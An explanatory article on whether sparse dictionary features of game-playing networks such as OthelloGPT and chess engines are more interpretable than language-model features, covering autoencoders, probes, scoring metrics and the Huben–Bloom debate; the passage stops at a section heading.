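# Are sparse dictionary features of game-playing networks more interpretable than those of language models?

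## Sparse dictionaries, game networks and what "interpretable" can mean

Sparse dictionary methods split a neural network's internal activity into thousands of components called features, in the hope that each will stand for one concept a person can name. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network by its inner workings as well as by its inputs and outputs. Most of this work concerns language models, but nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers have no answer key for checking the features. In a game such as chess, a program can work out whether a knight stands on f3 (one square of the board), and researchers can then compare a feature with the facts. They disagree about whether this makes the features of game-playing networks clearer than those of language models, or only easier to check.

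### Activations and superposition

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activation vectors, and passes them through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the last. In the two game networks that dictionary researchers have used most, each vector has 512 entries. A single entry, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things rather than standing for one concept.

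The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each concept gets a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more concepts than that, some directions must overlap, and measuring one concept also picks up traces of others.

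Their smallest example packs two concepts into a single number. Let each concept be on (1) or off (0), independently of the other, and store only the difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means only the first concept is on, and −1 means only the second is. Zero means neither is on, or both are and they cancel. If each concept is on one time in a hundred, both are on together one time in ten thousand, so a decoder that treats positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second is almost always right. A purely linear readout captures only half the variance of each concept, however rare the concepts are. The packing works because few concepts are on at once, and dictionary methods rely on the same sparsity to separate them.

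### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write the approximation like this, for an activation vector x:

x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is a direction of length one, the same for every input. The number fᵢ(x), which is never negative, gives the strength of that direction on this particular input, and b is a constant offset. A dictionary feature is one such direction together with its strength. To get the strengths, the SAE multiplies x (less the offset) by a learned matrix, adds a learned constant to each result and sets anything negative to zero. Training then adjusts all the learned numbers to make this quantity small, on average over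 many activations:

‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

Here x̂ is the reconstructed vector. The left-hand term penalises reconstruction error, and the sum penalises feature activity. The coefficient λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for sparsity. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on one input. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features on 512-dimensional activations.

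This objective rewards accurate reconstruction with little activity, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the resulting features mean anything. It also favors single features for combinations that occur often, which matters a good deal for board games. If a knight on f3 often appears together with a castled king, one feature for the combination requires less activity than two features for its parts. An SAE can therefore break a concept into several narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting, even where the network has one clean direction for it.

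### Probes and transcoders

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a chosen concept from a network's activations. The main difference from an SAE is that a probe is trained on labels supplied by the researcher. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) uses a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. Each probe turns the 512 activations into probabilities for 13 possibilities: empty, or one of the twelve kinds of piece. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for probes on a network with random weights.

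A good probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The network's next moves were then legal on a board without the piece 92% of the time, up from about 41%. This is strong evidence that the direction matters to play, but it does not show that an SAE, which works without labels, would find the same direction.

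A transcoder is a sparse dictionary for a step of computation. Each layer of a transformer (the design behind today's language models) contains an MLP, a block that transforms the vector at each position separately. The transcoder takes the MLP's input and is trained to reproduce its output using a few active features, so the features describe both what is present in the input and what the block does with it. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained transcoders on a chess engine and kept only a fixed number of the largest feature strengths instead of penalizing activity. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies transcoders to language models. In both cases, researchers label features by looking at the inputs that activate them most, then test some of the labels by intervening on the features.

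### Three kinds of game network

Some game networks are small language models trained to continue lists of moves. The best known is OthelloGPT, introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre, and Black moves first. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who cannot make such a move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

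In Othello, one move can flip discs several squares away in several directions, so the list of moves doesn't directly show a disc's colour, though a program can easily compute it. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, with no board and no rules in the input. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, and they could read the board from its activations with a nonlinear probe. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, did so with a linear probe after relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours". OthelloGPT is still a standard test case. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, use it to study how a network's activity changes when a move breaks the rules.

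Karvonen's chess networks belong to the same family. They were trained on 16 million human games, written as text and processed one character at a time. The larger of the two produced legal moves 99.8% of the time.

Chess engines receive the board itself as input. Leela Chess Zero (LC0) is an open-source engine whose transformer plays at grandmaster level even without searching ahead. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that has gone into LC0. The input is 64 tokens, one per square, each recording which piece stands there now and in the seven previous positions, with the board oriented to the side to move. The network returns a preference over moves and a forecast of win, draw or loss. This input format affects how much we learn from finding a feature such as "knight on f3". A chess network given only a list of moves, as OthelloGPT is for Othello, had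 to work out where the knight is. In the first layer of LC0, the same feature may do little more than restate the input.

The remaining group is reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by acting and collecting reward. Much of the work on them uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives the puzzle as a grid of symbols, while the agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) receives a colour image. Both agents keep 32 numbers for every square of the grid in each layer.

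The concepts here often concern the future, such as the direction in which a box will next leave a square, so a program can label them only after the episode ends. Bush and colleagues used probes, and Taufeeque and colleagues read the stored numbers directly, so neither group needed a sparse dictionary. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains an SAE on a game-playing agent and compares its features with concepts such as the shape and the bucket the agent selected. The SAE's training objective also rewards features that help predict the agent's action, which biases them towards behaviour.

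### Scoring a "knight on f3" feature

Suppose a program checks 10,000 chess positions and finds a knight on f3 in 2,000 of them. A feature fires in 1,000 of the 10,000 positions, 950 of which have a knight on f3.

Precision is the share of the feature's firings where the concept holds: 950 / 1,000 = 0.95. Recall is the share of the concept's cases where the feature fires: 950 / 2,000 = 0.475. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the smaller number:

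F1 = 2 × 0.95 × 0.475 / (0.95 + 0.475) ≈ 0.63

This feature's F1 of 0.63 combines high precision with low recall. When the feature fires, there is a 95% chance that the knight is on f3, but it misses more than half of the positions with a knight there. Other features may cover the missing cases, so this feature would count differently in the two board-game scores of Karvonen and colleagues. Coverage takes the F1 of the best single feature for each fact, while board reconstruction pools all features with a precision of at least 0.95. Even a useless feature can have an F1 well above zero. One that fired on every position would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33, and its F1 would be higher for a more common concept.

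Whether a feature "fires" also depends on a chosen threshold, since activation strength is a matter of degree. Karvonen and colleagues count a feature as on when it exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and try ten fractions from 0 to 0.9. Lin and colleagues use 10%. At that threshold, one LC0 feature for an opponent's knight reached 100% precision and recall. Another, for checks that lead to the player losing a rook or queen behind the king, had 71.5% precision and 11.6% recall, for an F1 of about 0.20.

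### Five senses of "interpretable"

*Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, calls a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. In practice, researchers test several different properties under that name, and they often disagree about game networks because they rely on different tests. Shi and colleagues similarly sort claims about features into levels, from "the information can be read out" to "the account predicts what happens under new interventions", and warn that evidence for a claim at one level does not automatically support a claim at another.

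In the loosest sense, a feature is interpretable if a person can describe it. Lin and colleagues had three chess players rate LC0 features from 1 to 5 by how consistent the activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and ordinary neurons 2.05. In language models, an example is a feature that fires on apostrophes in one kind of context, which researchers identify by reading the passages where it is strongest. Such descriptions are easy to produce, and Shi and colleagues report that the strongest examples can support confident descriptions even of random directions.

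A stricter definition of "interpretable" requires that someone can check a feature's description. A few lines of code can check "an opponent's knight stands here" in every case. Some language concepts can be checked too, such as "this text is in French", using a collection of texts sorted by language. But no program can determine whether a remark is sarcastic. For descriptions like that, researchers often use automated interpretability scores instead, which measure how well a language model can use the description to predict when the feature fires.

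A dictionary can also be judged by whether it contains the concepts people expected. Chess has 768 facts of the form "this piece is on this square" (64 squares times twelve kinds of piece), and a researcher can look for a feature that matches each one. A dictionary could lack features for half of these facts even if the features it does have are accurate and well described. In language, one might expect a feature for words that begin with S. Shi and colleagues describe how such a feature can fail to fire on particular words because a narrower feature for the word itself fires instead. This is called absorption, and looking only at the places where the broad feature fires will not reveal it.

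A dictionary may also count as interpretable if it accounts for most of what the network does. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the network's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of its skill at predicting moves remained. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features scored about the same on measures of this kind, although the larger ones matched the board better, so a dictionary can capture more of the expected concepts without accounting for more of the network's behaviour. For language models, Shi and colleagues cite dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance in one layer's activations. They also cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the researchers found their feature-based explanations satisfying on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The two percentages measure different things, since the first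 is variance explained and the second is the share of prompts on which the researchers were satisfied with their own explanations.

In the most demanding, causal sense, a feature is interpretable if changing it changes the network's behaviour as its description predicts. Lin and colleagues tested this in a chess position where White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. A black rook would defend the pawn, but a black knight stands between them. The researchers took a feature that marks squares an enemy rook defends along its row and switched it on at h7, as if the rook did defend the pawn. The probability LC0 gave to the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, as it should if the description is right. However, a component can have an accurate label and still matter little to the network. In a language-model example that involves single neurons rather than dictionary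 features, Shi and colleagues report that removing one neuron that detects French text raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

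## The case that game features are clearer

The argument that game features are clearer starts from the fact that a program can check them. Karvonen and colleagues based their 2024 study on this fact, and in their slides they give three reasons for working with board games: the game state is explicit, the possible features are easy to list, and the labels are objective.

The rules of chess fix the list of piece positions before anyone trains a dictionary, so a researcher can't look at a feature's strongest examples and then pick whichever description fits. A program also labels positions where the feature is inactive, so researchers can find cases it missed. Legal moves depend on where the pieces are, so a network that almost never makes an illegal move presumably represents their positions. If a language model's dictionary has no feature for sarcasm, the dictionary may have missed the concept,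 or the model may never have had it. In chess, researchers can often distinguish these cases with a linear probe.

### Five hundred dictionaries for each game

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on a chess network and more than 500 on OthelloGPT. Both networks have eight layers. The SAEs reconstructed the residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads and adds to) after the sixth layer, where linear probes could already recover many properties of the board. Each training run used 300 million tokens. The dictionaries differed in size, training method and sparsity coefficient λ.

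The study defines a board-state property as a function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1. Piece positions give the 768 chess properties already described and 128 in Othello (64 squares times two owners). For chess, the researchers added strategic properties. Twelve concern the whole board, such as whether the player to move is in check or could capture the opposing queen. Another 64 record which squares the opponent threatens, and 64 more record which squares the player can legally move to. The researchers added none for Othello because OthelloGPT learned from random legal moves, which involve no strategy.

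Written as a formula, the rule for when a feature counts as on is:

φᵢ,ₜ(x) = 1 if fᵢ(x) > t · fᵢᵐᵃˣ, and 0 otherwise

Here fᵢᵐᵃˣ is the feature's maximum strength in the data, and t is the chosen fraction. For a list G of properties, coverage is then

Coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_{i,t} F1(φᵢ,ₜ ; g)

This average of the best F1 for each property g equals 1 only if every property has a feature that matches it perfectly. The formula allows a different threshold for each property, but the paper's text describes choosing one threshold for the whole list. Cao and colleagues, who reuse the scoring code, also describe a single threshold. Sharing a threshold cannot raise the score. The best threshold was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

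To measure board reconstruction, the researchers first used 1,000 games to label each feature with every property it predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. One feature can have several labels, such as a black queen on d5 and a white pawn on d4. On another 1,000 games, they marked a property as present whenever any feature with that label fired, compared the resulting board with the real one, and averaged the F1 score over positions. A feature that got its label by chance on the first set of games will make mistakes on the second.

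### The scores and the random-weight control

These are the best scores for piece positions across all the dictionaries, with the activations taken only just before White's moves:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random-weight network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
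| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The top row comes from SAEs trained on a network with the same design but random weights. This network has learned nothing about chess, but its activations still depend on its input, so they contain some information about recent characters and how far the game has gone. Coverage also uses the best match for each property among thousands of features, so some decent matches will occur by chance. We need this control to tell how much of the 0.48 comes from these two sources, and it shows that most of the score depends on what the network learned in training.

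On move three of a chess game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so one can predict most of the board from the move number alone. Karvonen and colleagues therefore exclude pieces on their starting squares, which would otherwise inflate the reconstruction score. They demonstrate this with an SAE on the first layer of the chess network, where probes find very little information about the board. The SAE's score is 0.01 under their rule and 0.52 if those pieces count.

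Evaluations without an answer key do not always separate learned structure from chance this well. Shi and colleagues report that, on several common ones, SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained SAEs. Their control randomises the dictionary and leaves the network unchanged, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, it is hard to attribute a jump from 0.01 to 0.85 to chance.

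The published Othello coverage score of 0.52 may be too low. According to Cao and colleagues, the scoring code averages over 192 properties, because it gives each square three possible states (mine, theirs and empty). It also masks the 64 properties for empty squares, so they contribute nothing and no dictionary can score above 128/192, or 0.667. If the published score came from this calculation, the average over the 128 real properties is 0.78, and the random-weight score rises from 0.27 to about 0.41.

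It isn't certain that it did. The probe's 0.99 in the same column is above the supposed ceiling, so at least that number must come from a different calculation. But rough arithmetic supports Cao and colleagues, who leave their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with the published ones. An Othello board fills from 4 discs to 64, so on average each player holds about 17 of the 64 squares, or 27%. A useless feature that fired on every position would have an F1 of about 0.42 for a typical square. That is very close to the corrected random-weight score, whereas 0.27 would be oddly low.

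### How a dictionary can rebuild the board with half the coverage

In chess, the best reconstruction score is 0.85 and the best coverage only 0.48. Suppose again that 2,000 positions out of 10,000 have a knight on f3, and that a dictionary has four features for it. One fires when White also has a pawn on e4, another when White has castled, and so on. Each fires in a different 500 of the 2,000 positions and nowhere else. Each therefore has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, for an F1 of 0.4, so the knight contributes 0.4 to coverage. But reconstruction needs only one of the four to fire, and one always does when the knight is there, so the rebuilt board is perfect on this property.

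Karvonen and colleagues give this explanation themselves, noting that many of their features precisely identify a configuration of several pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Whether these features count as clear depends on what one wants from them. Nearly every time one fires, its configuration is on the board. But a person looking for "the f3 feature" won't find it, and would have to collect several narrower features to recover the concept. An earlier search on OthelloGPT for one accurate feature per square found very few.

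The 0.85 score also depends on the rule for rebuilding the board. The researchers assumed that good features are precise but may miss cases, and they warn that other ways of reading a board from the features could give qualitatively different results. Their rule is simple enough for a person to follow by hand, but linear probes score 0.98, so either the dictionaries lose some of the board information in the network or the rule fails to recover it.

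### Checks, forks and pins

An appendix to the same study breaks down the strategic properties one by one. The last column gives the coverage for SAEs on the random-weight network:

| Property | Linear probe | Reconstruction | Coverage | Coverage, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
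| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Squares the opponent threatens | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Squares open to a legal move | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Player can capture the queen | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

En passant is the most impressive result in the table. It is a pawn capture available only on the turn after an opposing pawn advances two squares and lands beside the player's own pawn. It is rare, and recognizing that it is available requires knowing where the pawns are. A single feature tracks its availability with an F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.06 for the random-weight network, even though the SAE was trained without labels for the rule.

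The perfect score for check deserves less weight because chess notation puts a plus sign after a checking move. The games printed in the paper include these signs, so the network may only have to retain a character it has just processed.

Some of the other high scores mean little because the control, a network with random weights, scores almost as high. The feature for "player has a queen" reaches 0.96, but the control's best feature reaches 0.93, presumably because most players still have their queen early on and the activations reveal the move number. For "player can give check", training raises coverage by only 0.02. A feature that fired on every position would do about as well if checks were available in slightly more than a third of positions.

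Pins are harder to reconcile with the view that game features are clear. A pinned piece can't move without exposing the king behind it. The best feature for pins has an F1 of 0.33, barely above the control's 0.25. The network partly explains the low score, since even a linear probe reaches only 0.67, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the network does not represent such properties linearly. But a probe on the random-weight network scores 0.00 for pins, so the trained network has evidently learned a good deal about them, and little of it ends up in any single feature. The paper's "pin detector" is narrower than its name suggests. It fires when a player answers a diagonal check with a move that creates a pin, so it may be clear and still miss most pins.

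The appendix also lists lower scores for piece positions (0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage) than the main table does, and doesn't explain the difference. The methods rank in the same order, but the second decimal place of these scores is probably not very reliable.

### Using the answer key to compare dictionaries

If researchers can score a dictionary against the rules, they can also find out which training methods work. Karvonen and colleagues used their scores to test a method of their own. The ordinary penalty, λ Σ fᵢ(x), has a side effect: it pushes strengths below the values that would reconstruct the activations best. Gated SAEs, an existing remedy, decide separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is. The new method, p-annealing, keeps the standard SAE and changes the penalty to

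λ Σ fᵢ(x)ᵖ

where p starts at 1 and falls to 0.2 during training. At p = 1, two features at strength one half cost as much as one feature at full strength. At p = 0.2 the pair costs about 1.74 times as much, so there is now a reason to use one feature instead of two. The change is gradual because training with a low p from the start tends to get stuck in poor solutions. Standard SAEs trained this way reached about the same coverage as Gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation for each pass.

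*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) has adopted the same 768 chess properties and coverage score. It's not clear how finely this measure can rank newer dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found no significant difference on these scores between its nested-dictionary design and four others, and the designs' best results were fairly similar. By contrast, Cao and colleagues compared eight designs on OthelloGPT at roughly equal sparsity (L0 between 184 and 260), and the reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. Designs may differ less at their best settings than at a sparsity imposed on all of them, but the two comparisons also used partly different designs, so it's hard to be sure.

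### A list that researchers chose

Karvonen and colleagues picked the strategic properties for their scores from their own knowledge of chess and from earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero, and they acknowledge that the list may leave out important concepts. This reliance on a human-written list is the main limit of their scores. It hardly matters for piece positions, since the rules determine where a piece can stand, but it matters more for strategy. A feature for a useful pattern that no chess book has named would not raise the score, however clear it was, so a low score could mean that the network divides up the game differently from us.

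The scores also leave most of a dictionary unexamined. Coverage uses only the best feature for each property, so the 768 piece positions need at most 768 features. In a dictionary of 8,192, the other 7,424 could respond to anything without lowering the score. Reconstruction also ignores every feature without a high-precision label. This gap matters because the researchers found on inspection that many features reflect surface properties of the text, such as the presence of certain tokens. A high score therefore shows that the dictionary contains clear features for the listed concepts, but not that a feature picked at random would be clear, which is closer to what people usually ask about language models.

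The study also doesn't score a language model's dictionary for comparison. It makes a good case that researchers can measure the clarity of features better in games, but the claim that game features are clearer is an inference.

### Do dictionaries beat probes?

In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs separate compositional features (those built from simpler parts) better than linear probes do. They trained their own OthelloGPT and examined its residual stream layer by layer.

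To study disc colour, they trained SAEs from ten random starting points and took the top 50 features from each, keeping those with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a feature is more active on a random position where a fact holds than on one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0.7 is a fairly low bar. They then mapped which squares these features could classify. In layer 1 these are mostly corners and edges, and in layers 2 and 4 they shift towards the central squares and the edges. For the probes, they counted how many MLP neurons have weights that point roughly the same way as each square's probe (a cosine similarity above 0.2). That map looks more scattered, and they count the difference in favour of SAEs.

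The two maps measure different things. One shows which squares a selection of dictionary features can classify, and the other shows how many individual neurons line up with a probe. If a network stored a square in a direction spread over hundreds of neurons, the neuron map would look scattered even though a probe could still read the square perfectly. Du and colleagues never scored SAEs and probes on a common metric. Karvonen and colleagues did, and their probes matched or beat the SAEs on every property, simple or compositional. That comparison is hardly fair, because the probes had labels and the SAEs did not. SAEs may also find patterns that nobody thought to label.

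The same paper offers a possible example of such a pattern. A disc in Othello is stable if no later move can flip it, and holding stable discs is a large part of good play. Du and colleagues labelled 104,000 positions for stability and looked for features with an AUROC above 0.8. Most of these features were in layers 2 to 4. One feature in layer 2 reaches 0.95 for a corner square and 0.91, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.86 for the next four squares along the edge.

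We would expect that steady decline from a feature for "someone has taken this corner", since under their labelling a disc on the edge becomes stable only when an unbroken chain connects it to a corner. Du and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that simpler features for corners and edges might together look like stability. They also note that results varied between the two runs they compared.

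The labels also have a problem. As the paper describes the rule, any disc on the edge next to a stable disc counts as stable, whatever its colour. But if Black holds a corner and White the square beside it, Black can still flip the white disc by playing on its other side. A program that followed this definition would wrongly label the white disc as stable. Because this is a game, though, anyone who knows the rules can spot the mistake and run the test again.

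### Features that point to a square

In the chess and Othello networks above, one activation vector represents the whole board. Chessformer networks keep a separate vector for every square, so researchers can see which squares a feature fires on as well as in which positions. Monroe and colleagues studied Maia-3, a Chessformer network that predicts which move a human player of a given strength will make. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which uses features from one layer to help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. They then looked at the positions and squares where its features were most active.

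Some features that made no sense from whole positions became obvious once the researchers could see which square they were active on. One marks squares where the player's knight could move to give check. Another marks an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop. A feature that activates on a crowded middlegame position could be responding to dozens of things, but there are far fewer possibilities if it activates specifically on the knight on c6. This is an advantage over most language-model features, though it comes more from the design of the network than from the game being chess.

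The evidence is thin so far. Monroe and colleagues show 40 of 8,192 features, the first 20 from each of two layers. The order of features is arbitrary, so this is a fairer sample than a hand-picked one. They marked at least six of the 40 as "Not interpretable", and a few others have labels that join unrelated things, such as "Either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option". They chose the two layers partly because early tests suggested that features were most interpretable there, so features in other layers may well be less interpretable.

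The paper reports no precision or recall for any of these labels, although a program could check many of them in an afternoon, including the one about knight checks. The labels are based on reading the examples that activate each feature most strongly, as they usually are for language models. The researchers call these results preliminary.

### Steering with labelled features

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, combined labels assigned by a program with a test of what the features do. They worked with Maia-2, an earlier network that also imitates human players and takes a rating as an input. They defined 172 chess concepts that a program can label, including threats, king safety, tactics and pawn structure. They also collected over a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and plays the best move at a higher one.

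Linear probes could read the concepts about equally well at every rating, with an average accuracy of around 96%. So the network still represents the relevant threat when it plays like a beginner, but fails to act on it. The researchers then trained an SAE and amplified the features associated with the concept relevant to each position. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

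This is evidence of interpretability in the causal sense, and the result is easy to judge in chess because an engine can identify the best move. With a language model, researchers would often need a person to judge whether steering had improved the answer.

Steering with these features still falls well short of what the network could do. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, the share of best moves in the lowest band reached 82.8%, so either much of the usable information lies outside the features they amplified, or steering is a poor way to use it. They also chose positions where the network already finds the right move at a higher rating, which gave steering something to recover. It would presumably help less in positions picked at random.

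## The case that sparse dictionaries fit game networks poorly

Linear probes can read nearly every square of the board from OthelloGPT's activations, so the network represents the concepts a person would list. A sparse dictionary may still miss them, because an SAE is trained without labels for them. Robert Huben tested this in 2024 and concluded that an SAE can miss most of a network's simple, human-readable concepts even when linear probes can read them from the same activations.

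### Nine matches out of 180

Huben trained his own OthelloGPT, with eight layers and 512-entry vectors like the original. For each of the 64 squares, he trained a linear probe at layer 6 to tell whether the square was empty, held a disc of the player to move, or held an opponent's disc, which gives 192 facts to check.

He scored each probe direction by AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. He counted scores above 0.9 as accurate, a cut-off he called semi-arbitrary. The probes scored above 0.9 on 180 of the 192 facts. The 12 failures all concern the four central squares, which have discs on them from the start.

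Huben then trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the same layer and looked for single features that passed the same test. He found nine, all of which detect whether a square is empty. That is the easiest state to work out, because the network only has to check whether the square appears in the list of moves. To know a disc's colour, it usually has to keep track of flips. The best feature for colour reached 0.86, and it was for a corner, where a disc can never flip. The best feature for colour away from the corners reached 0.83.

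Some of the features at first seemed to mark legal moves. When Huben plotted their activity, several turned out to detect empty squares. They had scored well only because many empty squares are also legal moves.

Huben also trained ten SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. They kept finding the same squares, mainly the corners and the ring of 12 squares around the centre, so the choice of squares wasn't an accident of one run. He suggested that the ring squares stand out because players can use them from the beginning and they affect which other moves are possible, but he didn't test this.

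One feature that failed the test still tracks a clear concept. It fires when all five squares from F2 to F6 hold white discs, and more weakly when E2 to E6 do. Its direction was close to a probe's direction, but it was a poor classifier of any single square, and the test used a list of single squares. The nine features that passed are only the ones that matched that list. Huben was unable to analyse the vast majority of the features, so the number of readable ones could be much higher.

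### How much of the result comes from the set-up

Huben's network was not very good at Othello. He trained it on 640,000 games, compared with 20 million for the original network, and about 5% of its predicted moves were illegal, compared with 0.01%. His probes got 10% of squares wrong, while earlier researchers' probes got 0.5% wrong. An SAE may well find less in a network that represents the board less accurately.

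The SAE had problems too. It used tied weights, so one matrix computed the feature strengths and its transpose rebuilt the activations. Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher who replied to the study, worried that this made the dictionary worse. Another commenter thought the SAE was undertrained and suggested training it on 10 to 100 times as much data.

Huben tried some of these changes. Separating the two matrices helped a little, and moving to earlier layers helped more, with the best results around layers 2 and 3. The count rose from 9 to 33 of 180, but the dictionaries still had almost no features for the 20 squares between the inner ring and the edge of the board.

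The network's weakness probably isn't the main explanation. Another group had already trained SAEs on layer 6 of the original OthelloGPT, with several dictionary sizes and penalties, and one member commented that the results were extremely similar to Huben's. The group gave no counts and had not written up the work, so we can't tell how similar the results were.

A follow-up report, *Alternative sparsity methods*, used Huben's code and his measure to ask whether the sparsity penalty was to blame. All its SAEs read the activations after layer 3, and they differ in how they encourage sparsity:

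| Method | Facts matched, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| No pressure towards sparsity | 1 |
| Penalty that is lowest when one feature carries all the activity | 21 |
| Penalty on everything except the k largest strengths | 28 |
| Ordinary penalty, λ Σ fᵢ(x) | 29 |
| Keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero | 34 |
| Penalty on a smoothed count of active features | 38 |
| Choose how many strengths to keep separately for each input | 43 |
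| Keep the k largest strengths and shrink the rest | 45 |

Sparsity clearly has some effect, since the SAE without it matched only one fact. But even the best method matched only a quarter of the facts that could be read with probes. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because the search for good settings relied on educated guesses, and the report presents its results as a guide to which methods are worth studying.

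*Alternative sparsity methods* also suggests that OthelloGPT may not store the board one square at a time. Discs of one colour tend to form lines in Othello, so features for whole lines, like the one for F2 to F6, could describe a position more compactly than features for squares. A commenter on Huben's study suggested the same and added that, if this is right, changing the training method might not help much, but changing the games might.

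The best coverage that Karvonen and colleagues later found was lower in chess (0.48) than in Othello (at least 0.52). If lines are the problem, SAEs should do better in chess, where positions are less constrained. But the comparison is confounded because chess has six times as many piece facts and most of them are much rarer, which makes a high F1 harder to reach.

### Who picks the concepts?

Bloom objected to Huben's framing because "you don't get to pick the ontology", meaning the set of concepts into which the network divides its world. SAEs are useful because they work without labels and can find things nobody expected. A probe shows that information about a square is available, but a network can store that information in many ways, and an SAE should return single squares only if the network treats them as units. Nobody understood OthelloGPT's algorithm well enough to say that it does.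 On this view, the study shows that the SAE didn't return what Huben expected, but not that it failed.

Bloom did expect features for legal moves, because the network has to predict them. He also pointed out that the sparsity penalty favours merged features even where the network represents two concepts separately. He therefore predicted that small combinations of features would classify squares well, even if single features didn't.

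Huben agreed that the analyst doesn't choose the concepts, and said this was what worried him. A network might have one set of concepts that people would understand and another that is alien to us, and an SAE might return many features that look interpretable but still miss the human-readable set. If this happened with a powerful AI system, its overseers could read thousands of sensible-looking features without finding the one they needed.

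Huben wanted to show that "human-readable concepts exist in the network" and "the SAE finds interpretable features" do not together imply "the SAE finds the human-readable concepts". One counterexample is enough to show this, so the flaws in his set-up matter less here than they would for a general claim about how often SAEs miss things. They still matter somewhat, because a counterexample that disappears with better training mainly shows the danger of training an SAE badly.

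*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) also provides some evidence on whether OthelloGPT has two sets of concepts. Its linear probes classified squares after layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then removed the two directions each probe relied on from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%, which is chance for three options.

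The network therefore seems to have only one linear copy of the board. (The 33% figure makes sense if the researchers gave the three states equal weight. Otherwise, a probe that always answered "empty" should beat it, since nearly half of all squares are empty on average over a game.) An SAE feature that carries a square's state linearly has to draw on the same directions as the probe. If OthelloGPT has alien concepts, they probably divide up the same information differently, perhaps by lines instead of squares, rather than encoding a second board elsewhere.

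That makes Huben's scenario less worrying for this network, but it doesn't settle the argument in Bloom's favour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg had already shown that editing the probe directions changes the moves OthelloGPT predicts, so the network does use the information in those directions.

### One feature per square, or any precise feature

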